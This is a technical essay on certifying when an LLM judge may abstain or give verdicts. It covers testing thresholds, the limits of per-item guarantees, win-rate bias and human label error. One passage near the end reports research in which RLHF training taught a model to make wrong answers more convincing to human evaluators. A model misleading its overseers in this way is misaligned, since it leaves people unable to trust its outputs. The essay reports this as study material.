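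Testing thresholds in a fixed order does not require dividing δ among them. For ten prompts, the company can therefore test each prompt's thresholds in order and divide δ only by ten, however many thresholds each prompt has. Angelopoulos and colleagues found large gains over Bonferroni from fixed orders, as did Balaji, who set his thresholds on separate training data and started at the smallest accepted set that could possibly pass. At a target of three quarters of the model's own error rate, his average coverage rose from 5 to 16 percent. Pairs of thresholds have no natural order, because one pair may be stricter in the first threshold and looser in the second. The company would have to choose a sequence of pairs on separate data, much as *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) builds its list of single thresholds on one dataset and tests it in order on another.

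A binary search tests fewer thresholds. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's version, which tests about log₂ n thresholds for n labels. With 500 labels, that is nine thresholds, each tested at δ/9. But each result determines which threshold is tested next, so the search could have reached more than nine different thresholds, and it is not obvious that dividing δ by nine covers them all.

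The most permissive remedy is a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, after which the company may pick any threshold for any reason. *LOCUS* (2026) derives one from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one at any point. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true coverage at every threshold is within

ε = √(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

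of the observed coverage. For 500 labels and δ = 0.10, ε is 6.1 points. Applying the same inequality to the share of pairs that are accepted and wrong, one gets a bound on the disagreement rate by adding ε to that share and subtracting ε from the coverage. With 22 disagreements among 300 accepted pairs, the bound is (4.4 + 6.1) / (60 − 6.1), or about 19 percent. Certifying 10 percent would take roughly 335 accepted pairs without one disagreement. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses the same inequality for a method with two thresholds.

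*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) estimates from the data how far the error curve is likely to fluctuate across all thresholds together, so it does not apply a full correction for each threshold when several accept nearly the same patients. Badshah and colleagues have this sort of sharper correction in mind, but it relies on a large-sample approximation, so the guarantee is no longer exact at small sample sizes.

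Jawad and colleagues show the trade-off for prompts. Their simpler method writes 20 prompts using separate data and tests each at δ/20. It certified nothing in four of 12 settings. Their second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier test results, so the list is not fixed and an ordinary Bonferroni correction cannot cover it. Instead, a filter limits what the method learns from the held-out labels. The filter first computes a bound on the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is too high. Otherwise it checks the held-out labels and normally reveals only that the training bound was safe. If the check fails, it releases a rounded figure and counts the disclosure against the error budget. This method certified a prompt in all 12 settings, but sometimes a less useful one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 10 percent limit on one dataset, its prompt let through 58 percent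 of harmless messages, compared with 84 percent for the simpler method.

### What a published claim has to disclose

A reader cannot tell from the final threshold and its bound whether other thresholds, judges or prompts were tried. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied how choosing the model and prompt can produce a desired result when language models label text for statistical analyses. In 94.4 percent of cases where no true difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The paper recommends registering all configurations in advance and reporting the results of every one.

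A report on an abstaining judge should give how many thresholds, judges, prompts and confidence scores the developers tried, including those they dropped, and which labels they used for each. It should also say whether they fixed the list and its order before seeing the calibration labels, what error level each test received, and how many calibration sets they drew before one passed. *ShiftGuard* comes close to this standard. It declares a family of every combination of method, threshold and calibration size, and divides δ by the size of that family. Its two risk limits add no tests because they share one set of bounds. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) also reports results for every declared threshold, including one that misses its coverage requirement on every run.

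*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives two different objectives for its threshold search. The main text says that the search maximizes the number of accepted items, while an appendix says that it maximizes the number of correctly accepted ones. The Bonferroni variant covers the threshold pairs for one judge and one uncertainty score, but the paper compares four judges and three scores. A company that picked the best of them on the same labels would have to correct for those choices too. Two of the scores come from models trained on the calibration labels. Five-fold cross-validation keeps each item out of the training set for its own score, but the scores still depend on the other items' labels, so the proof, which assumes a fixed score, does not cover them.

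If no correction is practical, the developers can make a weaker claim. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, as Badshah and colleagues do, and explicitly claims no finite-sample guarantee for the result.

Outside auditors need the exact rule as well. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims only that some setting from a menu meets the standard. To refute this, an auditor has to rule out every setting, and the best-looking one will appear better than it is. If the menu consists of rules that accept up to K intervals of the confidence score, the number of fresh labels required grows roughly as

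K(1 − κ) / (κγ²),

where κ is the coverage the vendor promises and γ is the margin by which every setting misses the error limit. A vendor who names one threshold in advance removes K from the auditor's bill.

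## Does an agreement rate say anything about a single verdict?

Suppose the company planned its test in advance and was lucky with its 500 labels, so that accepted verdicts do agree with people 90 percent of the time. That rate describes a verdict drawn at random from all the accepted ones. An employee who opens a particular verdict, perhaps because a customer complained about it, can't conclude from the rate that this verdict has a 90 percent chance of matching what people would say. The phrase "unseen instance x" in the introduction to *Trust or Escalate* makes this mistake easy.

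### One rate, several kinds of pair

Suppose 80 percent of the accepted pairs are questions about facts, where the judge agrees with people 97.5 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent are requests for advice, where it agrees 60 percent of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 90 percent, yet no verdict has a 90 percent chance of matching human judgment. If the customer's complaint is about a request for advice, the chance that the verdict matches is 60 percent.

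The disagreements could be more concentrated than that. If medical questions make up a tenth of the accepted pairs, the judge could be wrong on every one of them and still meet the target. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point about a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95 percent of patients on average but might never be right for patients under 25.

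The overall rate limits how many accepted verdicts can be unreliable. If accepted verdicts disagree with people 10 percent of the time on average, at most a fifth of them can have a 50 percent chance of disagreeing, because a larger share would push the average above 10 percent. But you can't tell from the rate which verdicts those are.

Verdicts just above the threshold can have a higher disagreement rate than the average for all accepted verdicts. In the worked table, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 200 labeled pairs with 15 disagreements (7.5 percent). The 40 most confident verdicts had one disagreement (2.5 percent), while the 100 with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 had ten (10 percent). A company that lowers its threshold until the average reaches the limit will usually accept some verdicts with a disagreement rate above the limit, because the most confident verdicts bring the average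 down.

Disagreements can also favor one of the systems compared. Suppose the judge accepts 10,000 pairs, each with one answer from system A and one from system B, and people prefer A in 5,000 and B in 5,000. The judge agrees with people on 9,000 pairs and picks A in the other 1,000, where people picked B. Agreement is 90 percent, as promised, but the judge's verdicts turn a tie into a 60 to 40 win for A. This could easily happen if A's answers are longer or A is built on the same model as the judge, because judges tend to favor long answers and their own output.

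### Why labels cannot settle a single pair

Without assumptions about the data, no method can give each verdict its own useful probability of matching human judgment.

Two populations of accepted pairs can have the same 90 percent agreement rate but differ in how likely a given verdict is to match an annotator's label. In the first, a randomly chosen annotator has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the judge on every pair. In the second, all annotators agree with the judge on 90 percent of the pairs and all disagree on the rest, and the pairs they disagree on follow no pattern. The company draws 500 pairs and gets one label for each. No pair comes up twice, because each consists of a long question and two long answers. In both populations, the results look like 500 tosses of a coin that lands on "agree" 90 percent of the time, so the company can't use them to tell the populations apart.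 Yet a given verdict has a 90 percent chance of matching in the first population and either a 100 percent chance or none in the second.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) turns this argument into a theorem. The outcome is 0 or 1 (here, 1 if the verdict matches the label), and the goal is to give each item an interval that contains its own probability of a 1. A 95 percent method only has to succeed for 95 percent of new items on average, but it must do so whatever the distribution. Barber proves that the intervals of any such method must also contain the outcome itself at least 95 percent of the time.

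The proof replaces the population with a very long list of items drawn from it, each with a hidden outcome fixed in advance. Sampling from the list differs from sampling from the population only if the same item is drawn twice. For n labeled items and a list of M, the probability of a repeat is at most n²/M, or 0.025 percent for 500 labels and a list of a billion. On the list, an item's probability of agreement is 0 or 1, the same as its hidden outcome, so a method that works for every distribution has to cover that outcome. Samples from the list and the population are almost indistinguishable, so the method has to cover the outcome in the population too.

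In the first population above, this makes precise intervals impossible. An interval from 0.9 to 1 misses the outcome on the tenth of pairs where people disagree with the judge, so a 95 percent method has to extend its interval down to 0 for at least half of the verdicts. Those intervals give no useful information about whether the verdict is right. Barber also calculates the minimum average length for any valid method. If every verdict has a 10 percent chance of disagreement, a 90 percent interval must have an average length of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 95 percent interval at least 0.75. Better judges lower these minimums, though more labels do not. With a 1 percent chance of disagreement, the minimum for a 95 percent interval is 0.1.

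The theorem assumes that no single item has a positive probability of being drawn, which is not strictly true of text. The argument still holds, but its conclusion is weakened by at most the probability of a repeat among the 501 pairs. The company could also pay ten annotators to label the pair that the customer complained about. Their labels would tell it something about that pair, but it would then no longer need the judge for it. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) similarly shows that a distribution-free method cannot estimate the median outcome for a given item more precisely than it can predict a new outcome.

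### Promises for every pair, every group or chosen groups

Vovk distinguishes eight notions of validity by what is held fixed. Fixing the calibration set gives an (α, δ) guarantee, and fixing the item gives the promise the employee has in mind, which Vovk says usually cannot be achieved exactly. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman also proved a result, restated by Barber and colleagues, about methods that predict an interval for a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure. If the intervals must be right 95 percent of the time for each possible patient, under every distribution, their average length is infinite for almost every patient.

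The same argument applies to a judge that can abstain. Suppose a procedure sometimes accepts the judge's verdict on a certain pair. We can change the population so that the judge is always wrong on a group of similar pairs, including that one, that is so small that 500 labels will almost certainly miss it. The labels then look the same as before, so the procedure still accepts some verdicts in that group, and all of them are wrong. A 90 percent guarantee for each pair can therefore hold in every population only if the judge never gives a verdict.

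Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, that a method be right 95 percent of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A method that is right 99.5 percent of the time overall meets it, because even if all the errors fell in one tenth of the population, they would be only 5 percent of that tenth. The paper's main theorem is that no method does essentially better than this crude solution. By the same arithmetic, a company that wants 90 percent agreement in every such group of accepted pairs has to aim for 99 percent overall. At δ = 0.10, that takes 230 accepted labeled pairs without a disagreement, compared with 22 for a 90 percent target overall.

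The demand is so hard to meet because it covers every possible group, including one assembled afterward from the judge's mistakes. Barber and colleagues show that guarantees are still possible for a restricted class of groups, such as patients who are close to one another by some distance measure, and that how hard they are to meet depends on how complex the class is.

The simplest version for the company is to name a few groups before labeling, such as coding, medicine, writing and general advice, and calibrate each separately. In the example with facts and advice, the judge would then almost certainly abstain on advice. But each group has fewer labels, so its test allows a lower disagreement rate. With 125 labels per group and 75 above the threshold, the test at α = δ = 0.10 allows three disagreements, or 4 percent, while the pooled test allows 22 among 300, or 7.3 percent. For all four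 guarantees to hold together with 90 percent probability, each group can have only two disagreements.

The company can also group pairs by verdict and test each group separately. In the tie between A and B, 1,000 of the judge's 6,000 verdicts for A were wrong, or 16.7 percent, so a test of those verdicts alone would very likely have rejected the threshold. Separate tests reduce the bias but don't remove it. If every verdict for B is right and one in ten verdicts for A is wrong, A still gets a 55.6 percent win rate when the two are tied.

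Grouping verdicts by confidence gives calibration in the usual sense, which Barber mentions as another goal that researchers have pursued without assumptions about the distribution. The agreement rate for a confidence group is still an average over many verdicts. A verdict with confidence 0.93 on a medical question with long answers belongs to a medical group, a long-answer group and a confidence group, and the judge may have a different agreement rate in each.

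Saying more about a single pair requires an assumption, such as that similar pairs have similar chances of agreement. The company could then estimate a pair's chance from its labeled neighbors. Barber cites a result that the typical error of this approach shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features that describe an item. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels. The assumption is also doubtful for text, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

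### A shortlist instead of a verdict

Another approach is to offer a different guarantee. The two-stage method from *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* gives a shortlist for every question but a single winner for only some.

To build the shortlist, the judge ranks the candidates by the average probability that the simulated annotators give them. For each labeled question, the method records the human favorite's rank. With 1,500 labeled questions and α = 0.10, the shortlist length k for every new question is the 1,351st smallest of these ranks. If the favorite ranked third or better in 1,351 questions, three candidates are enough. Under the theorem, the favorite is on the shortlist with probability at least 90 percent "for any test input x". But the proof treats the new question as one more random draw, so the 90 percent is again an average over questions.

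To pick a winner, the method measures confidence as the gap between the judge's first and second choices on the shortlist. It sets a threshold for this gap by fixed sequence testing, using only the labeled questions whose favorite made the shortlist. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then picks the wrong answer in at most a share ε of the accepted questions whose favorite is on the shortlist. For a new question, a user cannot check whether the favorite is on the shortlist.

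The two steps together give an agreement rate of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) among accepted questions, or 81 percent when ε and α are both 0.10. This bound relies on the assumption that misses become rarer as the threshold rises, which the reported data support in all six settings shown. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena with ten candidates, the miss rate fell from 9.9 percent at a threshold of 0 to 0.7 percent at 0.8.

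The proof has another gap, because the 90 percent for the shortlist is an average over calibration sets, while the combined result applies to the one set the company drew. By Vovk's bound, with 1,500 labels the miss rate could be as high as 12.8 percent even after excluding the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets. The combined figure would then be about 78.5 percent instead of 81.

The experiments used ten candidates, a target of 81 percent, δ = 0.10 and 1,000 random splits of about 3,000 questions per dataset. The table gives ranges over four datasets. "One stage" means applying Jung and colleagues' procedure to all ten candidates, with the same type of confidence score.

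| Judge | Agreement without abstaining | One stage: coverage | One stage: success | Two stages: coverage | Two stages: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31–40% | 30–39% | 58–68% | 40–49% | 94–96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48–54% | 44–52% | 67–75% | 58–66% | 95–96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54–60% | 50–58% | 72–79% | 64–72% | 95–97% |

*Success is the share of splits in which agreement on the accepted test questions reached the target, as reported in* *Localize-Then-Decide*.

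These figures would strongly support the shortlist, but some of the published numbers contradict one another. One of the tested scores is the gap between the two highest average probabilities. Shortlisting the top candidates by the same average changes neither the judge's pick nor this gap, so the two versions can differ only in their threshold. For GPT-OSS-120B on Chatbot Arena, the one-stage version accepted 46 of every 100 questions with 81 percent agreement, and the two-stage version accepted 57 with 86 percent agreement. Those rates give about 37 and 49 matching verdicts per 100 questions, so the 11 extra questions would have to supply about 12 matches.

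The one-stage results have a similar problem. With the simplest score, Llama-3-8B averaged 74 percent agreement on Chatbot Arena, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between splits, but reportedly reached 81 percent in 47.6 percent of splits. With that average and standard deviation, it could have reached 81 percent in at most about 11 percent of splits, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much the shortlist helps.

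The "human choice" in these tests is also partly constructed. It is the answer that annotators preferred most often in pairwise votes, and nobody compared all ten answers. Where a question had too few candidates, other language models wrote more, and their prompts used a losing answer as the style guide to keep the new answers from beating the favorite.

The shortlist does not bring the company closer to a promise about a single question. It has the same length for every question, so it does not flag the hard ones. The patch argument also applies to a list that would contain the favorite 90 percent of the time for each question, in every population. The favorite in the patch could be any of the ten candidates, so the list would have to include each of them at least 90 percent of the time and would average at least nine candidates. The shortlist does help when the judge won't name a winner,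 because a person then has three answers to compare instead of ten.

### Win rates computed from accepted pairs

If a company computes a leaderboard's win rates only from the accepted pairs, they may be skewed, because the judge abstains where it is unsure and one system may do better on those questions. Abstentions are not random in practice. In the SCOPE experiments, abstaining lowered the disagreement rate, which random abstentions would not have done.

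The following example compares systems A and B on 1,000 questions. To exclude the judge's mistakes, suppose the judge agrees with people on every pair it accepts.

| Kind of question | Pairs | People prefer A | Accepted | Judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 400 | 260 (65%) | 360 | 234 (65%) |
| Advice | 600 | 210 (35%) | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 470 (47%) | 420 | 255 (61%) |

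People prefer B overall, but A wins 61 percent of the accepted pairs. The judge gives the correct win rate for each kind of question and makes no mistakes, so a stricter α would not help. The ranking flips because the judge accepts 90 percent of the factual questions and only 10 percent of the requests for advice.

If the company knows nothing about the 580 abstained pairs, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 25.5 to 83.5 percent. The company could weight A's win rate on each kind of question by that kind's share of all questions, which gives the correct 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 35 = 47 percent. But this works only if, within each kind, the judge's abstentions are unrelated to which system wins. A safer remedy is to have people label a random sample of the abstained pairs. With 100 labels, the estimate would center on 47 percent with a standard error of about 2.8 points. That is too imprecise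 to show that B is ahead, but it would remove A's false lead.

### Certifying a total directly

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, certify a total without relying on any single verdict. They ask whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. A judge marks every output as pass or fail and never abstains. A small set of human labels shows how often the judge flags a bad output (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags a good one (the false positive rate, FPR). If the model's failure rate is exactly α, the judge should flag a share

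α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

of all outputs. The model passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. To decide what counts as clearly fewer, Feng and colleagues subtract a margin from α′:

margin = z · √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

Here n_J is the number of outputs that only the judge has marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good human-labeled outputs. For a 5 percent chance of passing a bad model, z is 1.645. The last two terms account for uncertainty in the company's estimates of the judge's error rates.

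Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and people have labeled 500 outputs and found 30 bad ones. The judge flagged 27 of those 30, along with 47 of the 470 good ones. It has also marked 10,000 further outputs. Then α′ is 18 percent, the margin is 2.3 points, and the model passes if the judge flags less than 15.7 percent, which corresponds to a failure rate of 7.1 percent. With the 500 human labels alone, an exact binomial test would pass the model with up to 38 failures, or 7.6 percent, so this judge's 10,000 extra verdicts make the test slightly worse. If the judge had wrongly flagged only 9 of the 470 good outputs, the model could pass with a failure rate of up to about 8.4 percent, and the extra verdicts would help. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for when a judge helps, and it agrees with the result in both cases.

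Feng and colleagues say their test controls the chance of passing a bad model in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It limits this chance to the chosen level plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow but has no stated size. With 30 bad outputs, that term may not be small compared with a 5 percent level. They acknowledge that the proof relies on a normal approximation, and suggest the Clopper–Pearson bound for very small samples or rare failures. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the chance stayed at the 5 percent level. They also found that prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge only to make an estimate from human labels more precise, often passed good models more reliably than their own test did. They prefer their test because it shows how good the judge is.

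Since the judge marks every output, abstentions cannot distort the total. The same correction also handles one-sided errors, and Lee and colleagues use it to correct overall evaluation scores. In the example where the judge turned a tie into a 60 percent win rate for A, it picked A in all 5,000 pairs where people did and in 1,000 of the 5,000 where people preferred B. The corrected win rate is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 50 percent. The correction does not change the individual verdicts, so 1,000 of them are still wrong. A company that needs both a ranking and individual verdicts, for instance as training data, can use the judge's verdicts on all pairs for the ranking and apply the threshold only when it selects the training data.

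## Does agreement with the labelers mean the verdict is right?

Corrected win rates and separate tests for each group of questions still measure the judge against what annotators chose. If the judge and an annotator both pick the worse answer, every method described so far counts their agreement as a success.

The proof of the (α, δ) guarantee requires of the labels only that, among independent draws, the number of accepted pairs on which verdict and label differ follows a binomial distribution, which is true wherever the labels come from. If the company discarded its annotators' choices and labeled the longer answer as the winner in every pair, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee that accepted verdicts favor the longer answer at least 90 percent of the time. A judge with a strong bias toward length would pass with high coverage. If the company used coin flips as labels,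 every threshold would have a disagreement rate of 50 percent, so the judge would almost always abstain, and the guarantee would still hold.

The average guarantees are also relative to the human labels. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to claims that AI models make about images, says that its guarantee is "defined relative to the calibration labels." Other papers are less careful: *SCOPE* calls human preferences the ground truth, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the human label as the truth and the judge as a noisy substitute for it. In the test by Feng and colleagues, mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the certificate.

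### One vote, a majority vote and no ties

Jung and colleagues used majority votes as reference labels for the summaries and single votes for Chatbot Arena and Auto-J. A Chatbot Arena vote comes from the visitor who asked the question. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, then picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both as bad.

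The number of votes behind a label changes what 90 percent agreement means. If 70 percent of people would prefer answer A and the judge picks A, it matches a single random voter 70 percent of the time, the majority of three voters 78 percent of the time, and the majority of five 84 percent of the time. With enough voters, it would match nearly always. A target of 90 percent agreement with single votes therefore pushes the judge to abstain on questions that divide people, even when it can identify which answer most of them prefer. With majority votes, the judge can give verdicts on more of these pairs, but three in ten people would still prefer the other answer in this example.

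Jung and colleagues measured confidence only on pairs without ties, and *SCOPE* drops ties from all its data, so the guarantee covers only pairs on which the voter saw a difference. The company's log also contains unmarked pairs that people would call a tie. If ties make up a fifth of the accepted pairs and the judge names a winner in each, 90 percent agreement on the rest means agreement on 72 percent of all accepted pairs. The judge's confidence should be lower on ties, so they may make up a smaller share of the accepted pairs, but a company can find out only by letting its annotators vote for a tie and counting those votes as disagreements.

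### From agreement to correctness

Suppose that in every accepted pair one answer really is better, and that the judge and the label each name A or B. Let d be the rate at which verdict and label differ, and e the rate at which the label is wrong. The judge is wrong when it agrees with a wrong label or disagrees with a right one. If b is the share of accepted pairs on which the label is wrong and the judge disagrees with it, then

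judge's error rate = (e − b) + (d − b) = d + e − 2b.

Since b cannot be negative and cannot exceed d or e, the judge's error rate lies between |d − e| and d + e.

Suppose the judge disagrees with the labelers on 10 percent of accepted pairs (d = 0.10) and the labelers are wrong on 15 percent (e = 0.15). Out of 1,000 accepted pairs, that makes 100 disagreements and 150 wrong labels. If all 100 disagreements fall on wrong labels, the judge repeats only 50 of the labelers' 150 mistakes and is right 95 percent of the time. If all 100 fall on correct labels, it repeats all 150 mistakes and adds 100 of its own, so it is right 75 percent of the time. A company's report of 90 percent agreement does not guarantee either accuracy figure.

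Where the judge's error rate falls within this range depends on how often the judge and the label are wrong together. If this happens on a share s of accepted pairs, the judge's error rate is d − e + 2s. With the numbers of disagreements and label errors fixed, each additional shared mistake adds two wrong verdicts, because the judge must then also disagree with one more correct label.

In this example, the judge and the labelers must share some mistakes. The labels are wrong 15 percent of the time, so if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the labelers', it would disagree with the labels at least that often, and d would be 0.15 or more. High agreement with mediocre labels is therefore a warning sign. Here the judge disagrees with the labels only 10 percent of the time, so it must repeat the labelers' mistakes in at least 5 percent of cases.

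A company using the formula knows from the guarantee only that d is probably no more than α, so the upper limit α + e still holds, but the lower limit may not. Also, e is the labelers' error rate on accepted pairs, which may be lower than their rate on the whole log if the judge tends to accept easy pairs.

Rechecking only the disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the judge and the labelers share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed all 46 texts on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had differed from the annotators of a dataset of arguments about the minimum wage. The annotators were wrong and the model right in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 apparent errors and 10 of o3-mini's 35. These counts give an estimate of b. The paper notes that it did not look for annotators' mistakes in the texts where the models agreed with them. To estimate how common shared mistakes are,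 the company would need an expert to check a random sample of agreements. If the expert checked 100 and found no mistakes, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on shared mistakes would be 2.3 percent of the agreements at δ = 0.10.

### Two answers that everyone preferred

One of the accepted pairs that Jung and colleagues print is a puzzle in an invented language. The user gives four sentences with their translations. Three describe a cat ("aka blux fii"), a chicken ("aka jorr fii") and milk ("aka urf fii") as white. The fourth, "urf blux orto," means "the cat likes milk." The user asks how to say "the cat likes chicken" in the language.

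In the only sentence about liking, the thing liked comes first, so the answer should be "jorr blux orto." One chatbot answered "aka jorr fii," which is given in the question as the translation of "the chicken is white." The other answered "blux jorr orto," which by the same word order would mean that the chicken likes the cat. GPT-4 and every annotator preferred the second answer. The preference is reasonable because the second answer has the right three words and the first does not attempt the sentence. But the preferred answer is wrong, and a company would be mistaken to use the verdict as evidence that the chatbot can solve such puzzles.

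A second pair is more troubling because the rejected answer contains no error. Asked who Nicola Tesla was, one chatbot replied "A great electrical engineer." The other wrote a paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits him with discovering alternating current, which was known before he was born. The judge, Mistral-7B, preferred the paragraph, and every annotator again agreed. Some of them may have knowingly preferred a fuller answer with a few errors. The verdict is hard to defend for a user who wants facts, but it counts as a success under the guarantee.

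### Where people agree with one another

Jung and colleagues tested whether their judges abstain on pairs that also divide people. They drew 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena and had three to five crowd workers label each one. The 21 workers had all completed a bachelor's degree and passed a qualification test, and were told to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and to look up facts when unsure. With the judges' target set at 90 percent agreement, the workers' agreement with one another was 0.815 on the pairs the judges abstained on and 0.902 on the pairs they accepted. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the two answers were in length or wording, so the judges were probably not just abstaining when the answers looked alike.

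These figures are the average share of workers who sided with the majority, which is a forgiving measure. When three people choose between two answers, at least two must agree, so the share never falls below 0.67, and three people tossing coins would average 0.75. If every pair had exactly three workers, two workers chosen at random would have agreed on 63 percent of the abstained pairs and 80 percent of the accepted ones. That gap is wider than the one between the original figures, but two people would still disagree on one accepted pair in five. By the same arithmetic, even a judge that always knew the majority's choice would match a random person on at most 89 percent of the accepted pairs, so a 90 percent target would be about the limit for agreement with single votes.

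Other studies found the same pattern. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three language models compare corrections of grammatical errors, then had four people label 100 of the pairs. The people reached a consensus on 62 percent of the pairs where the models were unanimous and 38 percent of the pairs where the models split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with human coders mostly on texts that divide the coders, and that the models disagree with one another on those texts too. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions.

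Defenders of agreement as a goal can argue that for a joke, a recipe or a consoling message, there may be no right verdict apart from what people prefer. In that case the labels cannot be wrong, e is zero, and the promised agreement is all a company could ask for. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on chatbots that search the web, treats the winning answer as the one that better suits the user's preferences, not as the objectively correct one. Persuasiveness is an even clearer case. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, but a language model matched the majority 72 percent of the time.

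This reply is sound for a company that wants to know which chatbot its users prefer, and much of what people ask chatbots is a matter of taste. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. But 12 of the chatbots' responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error, including two on health questions. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. A log like this contains some pairs where the user's preference decides which response is better and others where the user can be wrong, and a single agreement rate does not separate them. The company could label the factual questions separately and have someone check the facts.

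### How often human raters are wrong

Few studies measure human error directly, because that requires a better label to compare with. Most instead have a second group of people judge the same items.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds training data from preferences, compared new human labels with labels that people had already verified. It separated objective pairs, whose labels were uncontroversial, from subjective ones. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes on AI-written programs that voters could run. Two experienced programmers then voted again on 470 of the conversations without seeing the original votes. *Search Arena* asked three experts to vote again on 100 of its pairs. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, had people label pairs of answers and allowed ties.

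| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | New labels with verified labels, objective pairs | 81% |
| | New labels with verified labels, subjective pairs | 76% |
| BigCodeArena | Each expert with the original voters | 80.4% and 86.0% |
| | The two experts with each other | 83.2% |
| Search Arena | Experts with the original voters, ties excluded | 68% |
| TaP | Annotators with one another, ties allowed | nearly 80% |

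The objective pairs come closest to measuring e. They suggest that ordinary annotators pick the wrong answer about one time in five even when the right one is not in dispute, though the verified labels may contain mistakes too. Estimating e from the other rows requires an assumption. If two people have the same error rate e and make unrelated mistakes, they agree at a rate of 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 83 percent agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 9 percent, and 68 percent to 20 percent. Some of the disagreement will come from differences in taste, which would make these estimates too high. *BigCodeArena* attributes most of its experts' disagreement to their exploring the running programs in different ways. Shared mistakes would make the estimates too low, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

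Adding annotators does not always produce a consensus. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people rate each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. The language model judge did much better on that quarter than on the rest. A company that calibrated only on pairs with unanimous labels would be testing its judge on the cases where it performs best, and the result would not carry over to the rest of the log.

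There is also indirect evidence of labeling errors in TL;DR, the summarization dataset that Jung and colleagues used. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels on 20 percent of the dataset, choosing those that its own model disagreed with. A summarizer trained on the original labels had a win rate of 59.4 percent against a baseline, and one trained on the altered labels had 60.2 percent. Since the reversals did not lower the win rate, many of the reversed labels were presumably wrong, perhaps half, which would be a tenth of the dataset. This evidence is thin, and a majority vote among labelers would remove some of these mistakes.

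Labelers make far more errors on hard questions. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors with 20 minutes and no way to run code struggled to tell working solutions to difficult programming problems from failing ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared human evaluations of a model's outputs before and after it was trained to win human approval. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, and on one set of reading questions from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. At rates like these, a company can learn almost nothing about correctness from the labels. Training had also made wrong answers more convincing, so the mistakes were not random. A judge trained on similar human preferences could well accept the same wrong answers, though neither paper tested that.

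### Random label noise makes the threshold stricter

Researchers in conformal prediction have studied wrong calibration labels for several years, and some of their results are reassuring. Suppose label mistakes strike at random, whatever the pair and whatever the judge thinks of it. If the judge is wrong at rate w, the company observes a disagreement rate of

d = w + e(1 − 2w).

If the judge's true error rate w is 5 percent and the labelers' error rate e is 10 percent, the observed rate is 14 percent, so the judge fails a 10 percent limit. For a judge that is right more than half the time, the observed rate is never below the true error rate. The company therefore sets its threshold stricter than necessary, and the true error rate stays below the limit.

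*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping calibration labels on a set of multiple-choice science questions. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the share of questions the system answered fell from 84.9 to 8.5 percent, and the share of runs that exceeded the error limit fell from 11 percent to zero. *IntroConformal* flipped up to 15 percent of its labels, and its true error rate fell from 5.4 percent to below 0.1 percent. Both papers call this graceful degradation, which is fair as far as safety goes, but a system that answers 8.5 percent of questions is of little use.

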